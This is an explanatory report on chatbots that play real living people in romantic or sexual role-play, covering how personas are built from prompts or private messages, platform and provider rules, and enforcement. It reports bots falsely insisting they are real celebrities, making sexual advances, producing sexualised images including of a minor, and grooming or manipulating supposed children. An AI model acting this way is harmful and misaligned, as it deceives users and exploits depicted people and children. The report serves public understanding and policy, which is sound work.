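# Chatbots That Play Real Living People in Romantic, Sexual or Personal Role-Play: Rules, Law and Enforcement

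## What happens when a chatbot plays a real living person?

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, a system trained on an enormous body of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. It can do this for nearly any kind of writing, so the same chatbot can answer as a helpful assistant, a pirate or Elon Musk. A chatbot's persona is the identity it speaks as, including its name, manner, history and sometimes a voice or picture. The depicted person is the real living person whom a persona represents. That person usually takes no part in the conversation and does not know it is happening.

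Chatbots that play real people are popular, and intimate role-play is an ordinary use of the sites that host them. In such role-play, the persona acts as a lover, sexual partner, close friend or family member. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Character.AI, where users build chatbot characters and publish them for others to talk to, had over 20 million active users and 18 million characters. Some of the characters are based on real people. "CEO Jungkook and you're his assistant", for example, casts a K-pop singer as the user's employer and possible lover, and had drawn about 25 million message exchanges. Among 1,468 of the site's most popular characters, both real and invented, 63% came with text that set up an intimate relationship with the user.

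### How a persona gets into the model

A language model has no fixed identity for a persona to replace. Each time the user sends a message, the chatbot's software combines instructions, background on the persona and the conversation so far into one text, called the prompt, and the model writes what comes next. Everything the model can do with a persona comes from its training or the prompt, and most bots of real people draw on both.

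A chatbot may need only a name to play a famous person, because the model provider (the company that makes the underlying model) trains the model on text that is likely to include interviews, news reports and fan writing. Rolet AI's *Character Creation*, a guide for people who build characters on its site, warns that a model may rely more on the name when the description is thin, and gives a famous scientist's name as its example.

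A chatbot has far less material to draw on when it plays a colleague or a minor influencer. In *From Memory to Behavior*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having a model sort influencers' old posts and replies into three collections: facts, speaking habits, and typical reactions to praise, questions or hostility. For each new comment, the software copied the three most relevant entries from each collection into the prompt. For one influencer, this raised the average score across four models from 46 with a bare prompt to 59 for speaking style, and from 71 to 78 for reactions. The score for factual memory stayed at about 96.

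The company that runs a chatbot writes standing instructions that come before the conversation and that users do not normally see. It can use them to give the chatbot a persona, such as that of a celebrity who has sold the company the right to use her likeness. It can also use them to limit which personas the chatbot will adopt when users ask.

Bot-hosting sites, such as Character.AI and Janitor AI, let people publish and chat with saved characters, called persona bots. A bot's creator supplies most of the persona by filling in a form. The text that tells the model whom to play, and how, is the character definition. Character.AI requires only a name and a greeting, which is the bot's opening line, but creators can add a tagline, a short description and up to 32,000 characters of backstory and instructions.

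Kieserman and colleagues tested which of these boxes matter by making 40 copies of one character, putting its age in a single box of each copy, and asking each copy how old it was. Thirty-nine gave the right age and one would not answer, so every box reaches the model. When the researchers entered conflicting ages in different boxes, no box consistently determined the answer, and the character was more likely to invent an age when there were more contradictions. A creator who writes "parody" in one box and "she is the real singer" in another probably cannot count on the chatbot to follow either.

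A user can start this kind of role-play without a published bot, by telling a general-purpose assistant that it is a certain singer and that the two of them have been together for a year. Users can also steer published bots away from their intended role. *Character Book*, Character.AI's guide for creators, lists four influences on a reply: the character's attributes, ratings and other training from past conversations, the user's saved description of themselves, and the current conversation. According to the guide, a bot built to play a word game may follow a user who starts talking about something else. A user can presumably lead a bot built as a singer giving backstage interviews into romance in the same way.

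A chatbot can imitate a private person by drawing on their messages. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a bot of their lead author from 434,085 messages he had sent or received between 2013 and 2024 on six services, including Tinder and Hinge. The software split the messages into short passages and, for each reply, retrieved the 50 that best matched the conversation. It added his personality-test scores, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The team did not train a model, and each reply cost about four US cents.

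Friends and colleagues who had known the author for two to thirteen years chatted with two participants at once and guessed which was really him. In 7 of 10 rounds they picked the bot over a human friend imitating him, and in 13 of 20 they picked him over the bot. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so the results don't establish a ranking of the three. The bot mostly erred by overdoing things, using too many emojis and bringing in a pet phrase too early in the chat. A jilted partner making such a bot would have less material, since the author supplied the test and the autobiography himself.

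The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on the person's own messages. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a small, freely downloadable model, which acquaintances chatted with for three minutes. The acquaintances took the model for the real person in 44% of chats, against 25% for the best model that worked from a prompt alone. They recognized the real person as real only 71% of the time. About 500 training examples were enough to match the prompted model, for less than five dollars of computing. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so the figures are out of date, but the cost is unlikely to have risen.

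*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that turns a person's chat logs, emails, screenshots or public interviews into a folder of text files, which other AI systems can load to play that person. The tool has presets for colleagues, celebrities and relationships, and its makers write that the relationship preset needs stronger consent and privacy protections than the others. Another project, *Ex-Partner.skill*, adapts the design to former lovers. Oddity Central's *People Are Creating Digital Versions of Their Ex-Partners* reports that young people in China have been giving such a tool chat logs, photos and social media posts, though how many do so is unclear.

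Memory keeps the persona consistent from day to day. According to Hwb's *Character.AI*, a guide for families on the Welsh Government's education site, the characters retain information from recent chats, and users can choose facts for them to keep permanently. An engagement the user invented in March can still be part of the role-play in June. Zhou and colleagues' tool turns a complaint such as "he would not say that" into a stored correction that shapes later replies.

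Separate software usually adds the voice and pictures last. Character.AI lets creators choose a character's voice and add an image, and users can hold voice calls with the character. The model's words can stay the same, but the user hears them in a humanlike voice while seeing a face.

### Who is involved, and who can see what

The bot creator, who writes the character definition, and the user, who chats with the bot, are involved along with the model provider, the bot-hosting site and the depicted person. One party can have two roles. Someone who builds a bot of an ex is normally its only user. Common Sense Media, a US group that rates media for families, points out that Character.AI built its own language models, which makes it both host and provider.

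| Party | The character definition | The conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Receives it as part of the prompt | Receives it as part of the prompt |
| Bot-hosting site | Stores it | Stores it |
| Bot creator | Wrote it | Does not normally see other users' chats |
| User | Can read it unless the creator hides it | Sees their own chats |
| Depicted person | Can find the page of a public bot, if they look | Sees nothing |

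The table describes the usual online service. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home cuts both companies out.

Companies see more of users' chats than the creators of the characters do, though users tend to worry about the creators. Character.AI's FAQ promises that creators never see conversations, according to Stealth Optional's *Can Character AI creators see your chats?*. But the company saves chats, and its employees could in theory read them, according to Tech.co's *Does Character AI Save Chats, and Is Character AI Safe?*. Google's *Chat AI Privacy Hub* says that human reviewers may read and annotate conversations after Google disconnects them from the user's account. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* reports on a study of privacy policies, which found that six leading US developers fed users' inputs back into their models, some with no way to opt out.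 Under terms like these, if a man pastes into a prompt a message that his girlfriend sent him years ago, a stranger may read it, or it may become training data for the next model.

A person whose old messages were used for role-play would have no way of knowing. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a Mac user's Apple Messages. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) notes that the other people in those threads neither approve the access nor are told about it. OpenAI says the plugin runs locally by default and reads messages only when the user asks for something in them. The plugin is not a role-play tool, but it shows how little effort it now takes to give a model access to old messages.

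### Describing, inventing, speaking as, deceiving

People who argue about these bots often confuse four things that a chatbot can do with a real person, such as a famous singer. It describes her when it says where she grew up, and what it says is true or false. It produces fiction about her when it writes a story in which she falls for a stagehand, as fans have long done in what they call real-person fiction. It speaks as her when it writes "I missed you today" under her name. It deceives someone about who is speaking when it leads them to believe that the singer herself wrote or said the words. Impersonation, as distinct from mere role-play, is presenting words or conduct as a real person's own so that someone may be misled in this way.

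Readers can tell from the text alone whether it is a description, a story or a speech in the first person. Whether it deceives them also depends on what they believe, and why. If a user has set up a scene and wants it played, the bot's "Yes, it's really me" is a line of dialogue, but the same words are a false statement to someone who found the bot through a search and sincerely asked if it was the real person.

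In Wellyanto and colleagues' experiment, speaking as a person was separate from deceiving anyone. The prompt described a man and instructed the model to write as he would. It didn't mention deception, a rival or a game to win. The deception came from the researchers, who didn't tell the twenty friends and colleagues until afterwards that an AI had been in the chat. Fourteen of them said they had suspected nothing. If the researchers had told them at the start, the bot could have written the same words without deceiving anyone.

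A chatbot can also deceive without speaking as anyone, for example by including an invented quotation in a factual answer. The person misled may also be someone outside the chat who receives a message without knowing that a chatbot produced it. *When Agents Learn to Be You* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested reusable persona files of the COLLEAGUE.SKILL type, warns that others may mistake the output of such a file for the depicted person's own words or intentions.

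### Two people who can be wronged

A misled user may give affection, secrets or money to a chatbot, believing it is the real person. Financial loss is plausible because all the models that Shi and colleagues tested complied with prompts to play deceptive scenes in someone else's name, including made-up emergencies that called for cash.

The depicted person's complaint is that she never agreed to be imitated, and this objection still holds when the user knows he is talking to software. Xiang and colleagues point out that a persona file gathers details once scattered over many conversations into one object that is easy to copy and reuse. In their tests on 50 simulated people, the files kept speech habits and personality traits as well as facts. Imitating one person can also involve other people's data. The man in Wellyanto and colleagues' experiment agreed to be imitated, but his archive also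 held the words of 2,949 other people, who had not explicitly consented.

Either the user or the person depicted may have a complaint when the other does not. A man who scripts a private romance with a singer is not fooled, so if anyone has a grievance, it is the singer. If she has approved the bot and is paid for it, she has a weaker grievance or none, but a lonely subscriber may still believe that she reads his messages. The hardest disagreement is over whether a chat wrongs a depicted person who never finds out about it. On one view, a private chat is like a daydream, and harm begins only when something leaks or reaches the person. On the other, putting someone into a sexual script without asking is already wrong, and the chat, unlike a daydream, is stored on a company's servers.

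### Five test cases

Two of the cases involve the same famous singer, who has agreed to neither. In the private romance, an adult asks a general-purpose chatbot to text him as the singer, who is in love with him. He wrote the persona, knows it is a machine, and shows the messages to nobody. In the false-identity case, someone publishes a bot of the singer on a hosting site. It flirts with whoever opens it and, when a user asks, insists that it is really her, as some celebrity bots on Meta's apps did in 2025.

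An ex-partner bot depicts someone hardly anyone has heard of. After a breakup, a man loads four years of messages, some of them sexual, into a tool that builds a persona from them, and he talks to it at night. He knows it is a chatbot. His former girlfriend wrote half of the messages, intending them only for him, and does not know the bot exists.

A licensed clone is made with the depicted person's consent. A creator with a large following signs a contract with a company, provides recordings and old posts, and receives a share of what subscribers pay to chat with a romantic version of her. The company discloses that an AI writes the replies, but some subscribers still come to think she checks the chats occasionally.

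In the labelled parody, a satirist publishes a bot that plays a politician. It answers questions in his manner, boasts about his worst decisions and flirts clumsily with voters. Its name and greeting both include the word "parody". The politician has not agreed to the bot and would not. Users post screenshots of single replies, some of which cut off the bot's name.

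## How common are bots of real people, and what do the sites that host them allow?

There is no reliable count of the chatbots that play real living people. The nearest thing to one is *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025), which collected about three million bots between July 2024 and January 2025 and analyzed the 2.1 million with a reasonably long greeting in English. Bots involving real people had drawn about 2.2 billion chats, roughly a tenth of the chats with bots from any fandom, meaning a fictional world, band or celebrity with an organized following. K-pop singers made up 6.6% of the fandom chats, celebrities (many of them YouTubers) 2.4% and athletes 1.1%, compared with 39% for anime and other animated series.

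To find the bots, the researchers started with the creators featured on the site's homepage, then visited the accounts those creators followed, and kept going until they had visited more than two-thirds of the accounts they knew of. They took at most five bots from each creator. Software then picked out the names in each greeting and grouped names that often appeared together, such as the members of a band. Language models assigned the names to fandoms, and one of the researchers reviewed the results by hand.

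This method can count bots of a K-pop singer, but it would almost never pick up an ex, a teacher or a colleague, because a name had to appear in more than 25 greetings to enter the analysis. The researchers could also collect only public bots. Kieserman and colleagues note that creators on Character.AI can make a bot private, and someone building a bot of a former girlfriend probably would. The 2.2 billion figure is therefore about famous people. It may include some bots that mention a singer without playing him, and it does not separate romantic role-play from other uses.

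It is unclear what the counter on each bot's page measures. Lee and Joseph treat it as a number of separate chats, while Kieserman and colleagues describe what appears to be the same counter as a number of message exchanges. The most-used bot in Lee and Joseph's data, a character called Scaramouche, had a count of 457 million, or about 23 for each of the site's 20 million monthly users. That figure is more plausible for messages than for separate chats. If the counter does measure messages, a fairly small number of devoted fans could have produced much of the total.

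Kieserman and colleagues gathered a newer and larger collection of 5.76 million Character.AI bots between April and August 2025, but they did not count bots of real people separately, so their study does not establish how common they are. They began with a list of bots that the company had published and noticed that it lacked popular bots of real people such as Elon Musk. They tried to fill the gap by going through individual creators' pages.

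Character.AI is also only one site. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) cites an analysis that put UK traffic to 110 AI companion sites at 46 to 91 million visits a month. It is unclear how many of those visits went to bots of real people.

### Celebrity bots on Meta's apps

We know more from investigations about what these bots do than about how many there are. In 2025 Reuters reporters spent several weeks testing celebrity chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Their story, published in Dawn as *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* (2025), describes dozens of flirtatious bots with the names and likenesses of stars including Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. Users had made many of them with Meta's bot-building tool.

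The bots often insisted that they were the real actors and singers. They routinely made sexual advances and often invited the tester to meet them. When the tester asked for intimate pictures, bots of adult stars produced photorealistic images of their namesakes in lingerie or in the bath. Users could also publish bots of child celebrities. One played a 16-year-old film actor, and when the tester asked for a picture of him at the beach, it produced a lifelike shirtless image.

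A product leader in Meta's generative AI division made at least three of the celebrity bots: two "parody" Taylor Swifts and one of the racing driver Lewis Hamilton. When the tester said he was single, one of the Swift bots proposed writing a love story about him and "a certain blonde singer". The employee's bots had more than 10 million interactions in all, but that total includes her invented characters, such as a dominatrix, so it doesn't show how many people talked to the Swift or Hamilton bots. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said she had made the bots for product testing.

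Stone told Reuters that Meta's tools should not have created intimate images of famous adults, or any pictures of child celebrities. He blamed the lingerie pictures on Meta's failure to enforce its own policies. He said the celebrity characters themselves were acceptable as long as Meta had labelled them as parodies, but Reuters found that some were not labelled. Meta took down the employee's bots soon after the reporters began trying them, and deleted about a dozen others, labelled and unlabelled, shortly before the story came out. Stone declined to comment on the removals.

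The reporters went looking for celebrity bots and did not say how many they tried or what share made advances, so their story can't show how a typical celebrity bot on Meta's apps behaved. It is good evidence that Meta hosted such bots publicly and that one of its managers had built some.

We also know little about what the depicted people thought. Dawn reported that Hathaway's spokesman said she knew about intimate AI images of herself and was considering her response, and that representatives of Swift, Johansson and Gomez did not reply or would not comment. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA, the US performers' union, was worried about stalkers. He argued that stars already attract obsessive people, and that a bot that looks and talks like a star and claims to be her could make the obsession worse.

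### Twelve real people in a test of fifty bots

In ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adult researchers posed as five invented children aged 12 to 15 and talked to 50 bots on Character.AI. The campaign group and its partner, Heat Initiative, picked ten bots to suit each child's interests, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions. The researchers talked to each bot for 15 minutes and gave the child's age within the first five. They then held longer sessions with the 26 bots whose replies included their own ideas and questions.

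The researchers logged 669 harmful replies over about 50 hours, or roughly one every five minutes. They classified 296 of these as grooming or sexual exploitation and 173 as emotional manipulation, a category that included claims to be human. Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician who advised the project, wrote that almost all the bots claimed to be real.

At least twelve of the 50 bots played real people, counting one called "Elons Muskes". Nine of the twelve talked with the same invented child, a 15-year-old boy who liked sports and YouTube. ParentsTogether Action does not break down the 669 replies by type of bot. The longest sexual conversations it reproduces are with invented characters, such as an art teacher, while its long examples from bots of real people are mostly about other subjects. A bot of the American football player Patrick Mahomes offered the boy cannabis gummies. A bot of the podcaster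 Joe Rogan agreed with him that women who invent rape allegations for money are a "real problem", and a bot of the internet personality Sam Hyde helped him plan to humiliate a transgender classmate.

A bot of the singer Chappell Roan explained to a supposed 14-year-old why the two of them could be in a relationship, but that bot isn't on the published list of 50. Some of the celebrity bots also spoke aloud, in voices the researchers considered very accurate copies.

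The researchers sometimes raised sensitive topics to see how a bot would respond, and only the livelier bots got longer sessions, so one harmful reply every five minutes is not a reliable estimate of the rate in ordinary use. But the Rogan and Mahomes examples show a problem for the person depicted that doesn't involve sex. Millions of strangers could hear a bot express views under his name that he may never have held.

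Character.AI had apparently tried to keep children away from these bots some months before. Harrison Dupré, in *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People*, reported in early 2025 that accounts registered to users aged 14, 16 and 17 could no longer open bots of people such as Jeff Bezos and Billie Eilish, though an account registered to an adult still could. ParentsTogether Action's researchers later reached Rogan, Mahomes and the rest from accounts registered to children aged 13 to 15, so either the block had lapsed or it missed many bots. Lee and Joseph note that the company banned minors from open-ended chat altogether in November 2025.

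### The rules, site by site

Hosting sites have very different rules on bots of real people. Character.AI's community guidelines, as recorded in ConductAtlas' *Impersonation Prohibition* in May 2026, treat public figures and private individuals alike. JanitorAI's content rules page *Harassment*, last edited in 2026, distinguishes celebrities from everyone else. Cantina, a chat app for adults in which people can bring bots into shared rooms, relies mainly on consent in its *Non-consensual Intimate Media Policy* and the bot rules published alongside it.

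The table lists Meta's rules as its spokesman described them to Reuters in August 2025. OpenCharacter is an example of a permissive site. Its developer talked to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism and has since sold the site.

| Site | Famous people | Private people | Parody and disguise | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | No impersonation; no use of a name, likeness or persona "without permission or outside of permissible contexts" | Same rule | Not mentioned in the clause | Keyword filter on new bots; removal after reports |
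| JanitorAI | Widely recognized celebrities allowed; influencers, streamers and sex workers barred | Barred | Changed names, avatars and disclaimers make no difference | Removal; no deadline given |
| Cantina | No impersonation without express consent; nothing misleading or implying endorsement | No impersonation without express consent | Clearly signalled parody and satire allowed | Classifiers, moderators and user reports; extra review of avatars |
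| Meta's bot-building tool | No "direct impersonation"; no sexual images | Not covered in the spokesman's statement | Celebrity bots acceptable with a parody label | About a dozen bots deleted just before Reuters published |
| OpenCharacter | None reported | None reported | None reported | One developer, who read some of the chats |

Character.AI's wording is the hardest to apply. It could mean that a creator needs both permission and a permissible context, which would rule out nearly every celebrity bot on the site, or that a permissible context can replace permission. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, points out that the guidelines don't define a permissible context, so creators can't tell whether fan fiction counts. The second reading fits what the company has tolerated, but researchers collected their bots in 2024 and 2025, when the guidelines may have been different.

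JanitorAI's rules are far more specific. The site allows bots of people with "widely recognized celebrity status" but not of streamers or influencers, however large their audience. The ban also covers anything recognizably associated with a streamer or influencer, including a Minecraft skin, a character they play on a role-play server, or the animated avatar some streamers use on screen. Altering the name slightly or adding a disclaimer doesn't exempt a bot. The distinction at least gives moderators specific things to look for, though whether fame should matter this much is a moral question.

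In Lee and Joseph's figures, K-pop singers and athletes account for about three-quarters of the chats with bots of real people. If most of them count as celebrities, Character.AI could adopt its rival's rule and lose only the remaining quarter or less of those chats, much of which involves bots of YouTubers.

JanitorAI and Cantina treat two of the five test cases in nearly opposite ways. JanitorAI would allow the published bot of the famous singer as far as her identity goes, because she is a celebrity. The labelled parody of a politician is more likely to break its rules, because the same page forbids insulting or degrading language about real people in bot titles and character descriptions, even as satire. Cantina allows the parody if the bot's name, description or behavior makes the joke clear, but it doesn't allow a singer bot that insists it is real.

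It is less clear whether Cantina allows a singer bot that is openly labelled as fan fiction. The company bans "sexualized content based off of somebody's likeness", but in a policy about images and video. A moderator would have to decide whether a sexual text conversation under the singer's name also uses her likeness.

The ex-partner bot breaks the rules of all three sites that have a rule about private people. It also breaks a second JanitorAI rule, which forbids sharing personal conversations without explicit permission, because the man's bot is built from four years of them. JanitorAI's page rules out depicting influencers "in any way" and has no exception for those who agree to the bot. On that wording, the site would not allow the licensed clone, even with a contract and a share of the revenue for the creator.

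### How sites find and remove the bots

Sites can check a bot when someone creates it, or wait until someone complains. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that Character.AI filters what creators type for certain keywords, such as slurs and profanity, but the filter let through a bot whose description included the word "pedophile". The researchers reported that bot, and it was still on the site several months later. This was a single report about a different kind of bot from those covered here, so it is weak evidence of the average delay between a report and a bot's removal. When ParentsTogether Action's researchers published their own bot, other users could open it at once, with no sign of a safety review.

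Sites could easily add a blocklist of famous names, but users could avoid it almost as easily. A filter that checked only for exact spellings would miss a bot named "Elons Muskes", whether or not the bot's creator intended that. A blocklist would not work for private people, because many other people and fictional characters share their names. Enforcing JanitorAI's rule against slight name changes therefore requires a person, or a fairly capable model, to recognize who the bot is supposed to be.

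For famous people, though, recognition doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The restrictions that Harrison Dupré tested in early 2025 show that Character.AI could identify many bots of well-known people and hide them from younger users, but it left the same bots open to adults. In December 2024, the company also deleted a group of bots based on characters from Warner Bros. Discovery franchises, including Harry Potter, and said that it acts swiftly on reported characters that violate copyright law or its policies.

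Lee and Joseph found that about 48,000 of the site's bots, or 1.6% of those they collected, accounted for more than 80% of all interactions. Moderators who reviewed only these bots would cover most conversations with celebrity bots, but this would not help private people, whose bots may have only one user each.

Cantina describes the most thorough system of the five. Automated classifiers scan text and images in some parts of the app for severe violations, then block them or pass them to a person. Moderators are on duty around the clock and regularly join public rooms. The company checks the picture used for a bot more closely, and forbids users from uploading a photo of a real person without that person's consent. It can also review a user's earlier prompts and comments when it suspects that an innocent-looking picture has a bad purpose. All this comes from the company's own account, which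 includes no figures on how many bots it finds or how long it takes to remove them.

These systems all rely partly on reports, and people can only report bots they have seen. Meta removed the bots after journalists had started asking about them. A singer's management can search a hosting site for her name, and her fans may do so too. The woman in the ex-partner case doesn't know the bot exists, and if it is private, searching for her name won't find it.

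### Pressure from lawsuits, payment firms and rival sites

Hosting sites have commercial reasons both to tighten their rules and to leave them loose. Lawsuits are one reason to tighten them. Harrison Dupré connects Character.AI's age restrictions with lawsuits, including one in which a Texas family alleged that the site's bots had romantically groomed their teenage son. According to the suit, a bot styled after Billie Eilish called his parents neglectful for limiting his screen time. The company did not answer questions about why it had introduced the restrictions, so the link to the lawsuits is an inference, though a reasonable one.

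Payment firms can act faster than courts, since a site that sells subscriptions can't easily do without them. In May 2025, pressure from payment providers led Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models, to remove content depicting real people. App stores have similar power over any service that depends on its app. Character.AI's app was the 34th most popular entertainment app in Apple's store in April 2025, according to Lee and Joseph. ParentsTogether Action asked the company to raise the app's age rating to 18. App stores don't have this power over small sites that people visit in a browser.

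Users press sites to loosen their restrictions. Kieserman and colleagues read Reddit posts by Character.AI users and found many more complaints about too little sexual content than about too much. Some users shared ways to get around the filters. The researchers warn that if a large site restricts its bots heavily, users may move to less regulated sites.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that after Character.AI barred teenagers from its chats, many Reddit users asked for alternatives, and small companies went there to recruit them. Dennis Colley, who launched a site called HereHaven in January 2026, said he was "totally trying to capitalise on it". Minh Luong got the first 10,000 users for his site, OpenCharacter, by commenting on a few Reddit posts and paying a handful of TikTok influencers. He said it eventually had 100,000 users.

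Luong let users connect their own models, including freely available ones with their safety training removed, which he said would "pretty much say anything". He said most of the chats were romantic or sexual role-play. He ran the site alone until he sold it. Rudolf Fancsiki and his wife run another such app, AICHIKI, from Romania and read the flagged conversations themselves.

These sites make money from users' attachment to the bots. Seewa AI, which Noé Campo built in three weeks, allows ten free messages a day and then charges $12.49 or $24.99 a month. When users go quiet for several days, the site sends an automated email based on their last conversation, asking, for example, whether their boss is still annoying them. Campo had so far gained nearly 400 users and about $100 a month in recurring revenue, which is not enough to pay for a moderation team.

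None of the four developers talked about bots of real people, and Seewa AI gives its non-paying users only a preset list of characters. The migration the Bureau describes concerns age limits and sexual content. But the same sites would be an obvious place to go for a user whose bot of a singer or streamer has disappeared from a larger site. The person depicted would then have to find and write to dozens of small operators.

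Campo told the Bureau that he can read every conversation on Seewa AI, although the site promises users that their chats are encrypted and stay between them and their companion. About a third of the photos users had uploaded were tagged "intimate", and a user could just as easily upload pictures of an ex-partner.

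## What do the companies that make the models forbid?

Bot-hosting sites that use another company's models have to follow that company's rules as well as their own. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, covers both developers who build on its Claude models and the people who use what they build. A bot of a famous singer could therefore follow the site's rules and still break the model provider's. Providers have much less control over freely downloadable models, such as those that OpenCharacter let its users connect.

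Neither OpenAI's usage policies nor Anthropic's have a rule specifically for romantic role-play as a real adult. Whether they allow it depends on more general rules, which apply mainly when someone may be deceived, the person depicted has not consented, the content is sexual, or the software produces a realistic face or voice. Each company combines these conditions differently, so one can allow a chat that another forbids.

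### Rules for users and rules for models

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, list what people may not do with its products, and anyone who breaks them can lose access. A separate document, the Model Spec, describes how OpenAI wants its models to respond. The spec is a target, and it is usually up to three months ahead of how the models behave, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

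A chat can break OpenAI's Model Spec without breaking its usage policies, or the reverse. Someone who asks ChatGPT for an explicit story about two invented adults doesn't break the usage policies, which allow erotica between adults, but under the Model Spec the model should leave out the explicit parts. If a man asks for a friendly message in a colleague's style, the model can reasonably write it, and he breaks the usage policies' rule on impersonation only if he sends it under the colleague's name. OpenAI acknowledges in the October version of its *Model Spec* (2025) that violations like this are hard to prevent through the model's behavior, because they depend on what people do with the text afterwards. It relies mainly on other parts of its system to deal with them.

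The Model Spec also ranks its rules. Users and developers cannot override rules at the top two levels, root and system, but they can change the defaults below them. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI told the model to go along with requests for role-play "without attempting to impose an objective point of view". That line is in a passage on neutrality, at a level that users can override, and it does not permit every character or scene. The ban on giving out private information about people is a root rule with no exception for role-play. ChatGPT can talk about a real singer's albums while playing her, but it should not give out her home address.

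OpenAI last updated the Model Spec on August 18, 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarizes that update and the previous one, from December 2025. Both summaries mostly concern teenagers, and neither mentions changes to the rules on erotica, privacy or voices. The October 2025 wording of those rules is therefore probably still current, though the August update also included small changes that OpenAI did not list.

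Anthropic's usage policy is also addressed to people, and a separate document, Claude's constitution, describes how the company wants the model to behave. Anthropic warns that its automatic safeguards may block a reply even when the user has done nothing wrong. Google has a prohibited-use policy for people and separate guidelines for its Gemini app, which list outputs that Google wants Gemini to avoid, including anything that sexualizes children.

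### Deception

OpenAI has a general ban on using its services to manipulate or deceive people, and it lists impersonation there alongside fraud, scams and spam. It does not define impersonation, but in this context the word most naturally means passing oneself off as someone else, not playing a role.

Anthropic is more explicit and forbids impersonating real people to misattribute content, mislead an audience about its source, or convince someone that they are talking to a human. It exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". A man who asks Claude to write a scene with a singer, for himself alone, is not misleading anyone, so he does not need the exemption.

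Both companies' rules forbid the false-identity bot. Anthropic also requires any chatbot that talks to the public to disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each chat or somewhere in the product's interface. A host could satisfy this requirement with a line of small print above the chat box, but it would still break the impersonation rule if the bot insisted it was the singer.

The Model Spec has two root rules that could also protect a misled user. One forbids the model to affirm or escalate an ungrounded belief that might cause distress. OpenAI's example is a user who thinks television newscasters are speaking directly to him, and someone convinced that a singer is writing to him through ChatGPT seems to be in much the same position. The other, added in October 2025, forbids the model to draw users into a relationship that undermines their relationships with people, or to initiate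 flirting. A bot that flirts with whoever opens it appears to break that rule, but it is less clear that a persona does so when the user has asked it to flirt.

These rules protect the user, so they do not help a singer who objects to being played by a chatbot when the user knows it is role-play.

### Consent, faces and voices

OpenAI's rule on likenesses comes closer to the singer's complaint. The company forbids using a person's likeness without their consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A private chat that the user scripted himself lacks the person's consent but does not meet the condition about authenticity. The word "could" means that this condition can be met even if nobody was fooled and the user did not intend to fool anyone.

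OpenAI gives photorealistic images and voices as examples of a likeness. It does not limit the term to these, so a name and a way of talking might also count. But both examples are things that people see or hear, so it is doubtful at best that the term covers a persona made only of text.

The Model Spec has a stricter rule on voices, which applies even if no one would be confused and the person imitated has consented. The model should speak only in the preset voice that the user or developer has selected, though it can change its tone and pace as a human speaker could. ChatGPT could read out a singer's lines in the selected voice, but it should not copy her voice.

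Anthropic bans non-consensual intimate imagery, including AI-generated imagery, and tools designed to make it. OpenAI bans "non-consensual intimate content", which sounds broader and could cover an explicit chat with a persona of someone who never agreed to it. But OpenAI does not define the phrase. Its Model Spec gives sexual deepfakes and revenge porn as examples of what it would still forbid if it allowed erotica, and people mostly use those terms for pictures and videos.

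The ex-partner bot is built from private messages, so it raises a different question about consent. OpenAI forbids attempts to compromise people's privacy, including by aggregating their private information or profiling them without authorization. A persona made from four years of a woman's messages fits that description fairly well.

The Model Spec, however, has an exception that lets the model translate, summarize or otherwise rework sensitive material that the user supplies, and the model should assume that the user has the right to supply it. OpenAI argues that this adds little risk because the user already has the material. That argument works for a summary of the woman's messages, but it is much weaker for a persona, which produces messages she never wrote. The exception also does not let the model add new restricted or sensitive content, so ChatGPT could use it to translate her old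 sexual messages but not to write new ones.

The model also has little chance to find out whether the man's ex agreed. When a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the request, OpenAI wants the model to assume good intent and never to ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. If the man says that his ex is happy with the idea, the model will probably accept that.

Anthropic's rule against compiling profiles of people is narrower, covering only profiles that are meant for sale, licensing or disclosure to third parties and that serve some other forbidden purpose. It does not cover a bot that the man keeps to himself. The company also bans violating privacy law and misusing private information, but it does not say whether reusing messages that someone willingly sent you is misuse.

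### Sexual content

Anthropic has the simplest rule on sex. It forbids using its products to depict sex acts, generate content about sexual fetishes or fantasies, or "engage in erotic chats". The rule has no exception for adults, fiction or consent, so it applies whether the persona is a real singer, an invented one or a creator who has signed a contract. Anthropic does not say what counts as an erotic chat. "I missed you today" is surely not one, but a long seduction scene that stops before any sex act might be.

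The Model Spec bars OpenAI's models from writing erotica except in scientific, historical, artistic or other contexts where it is appropriate. A request doesn't qualify for the exception just because it is for fiction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the model writes about the tension between them but leaves out the explicit details. By that standard, ChatGPT could write a fairly heated scene between the user and a persona, but the people on the train are invented, and OpenAI gives no equivalent example with a real person.

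OpenAI had planned to relax this rule. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would offer erotica to verified adults in early 2026. After two delays, the company put it on indefinite hold in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to those groups' objections, while TechSpot reports that OpenAI was refocusing on other products. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), the company wants to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do. The usage policies that took effect in November do not mention an adult mode.

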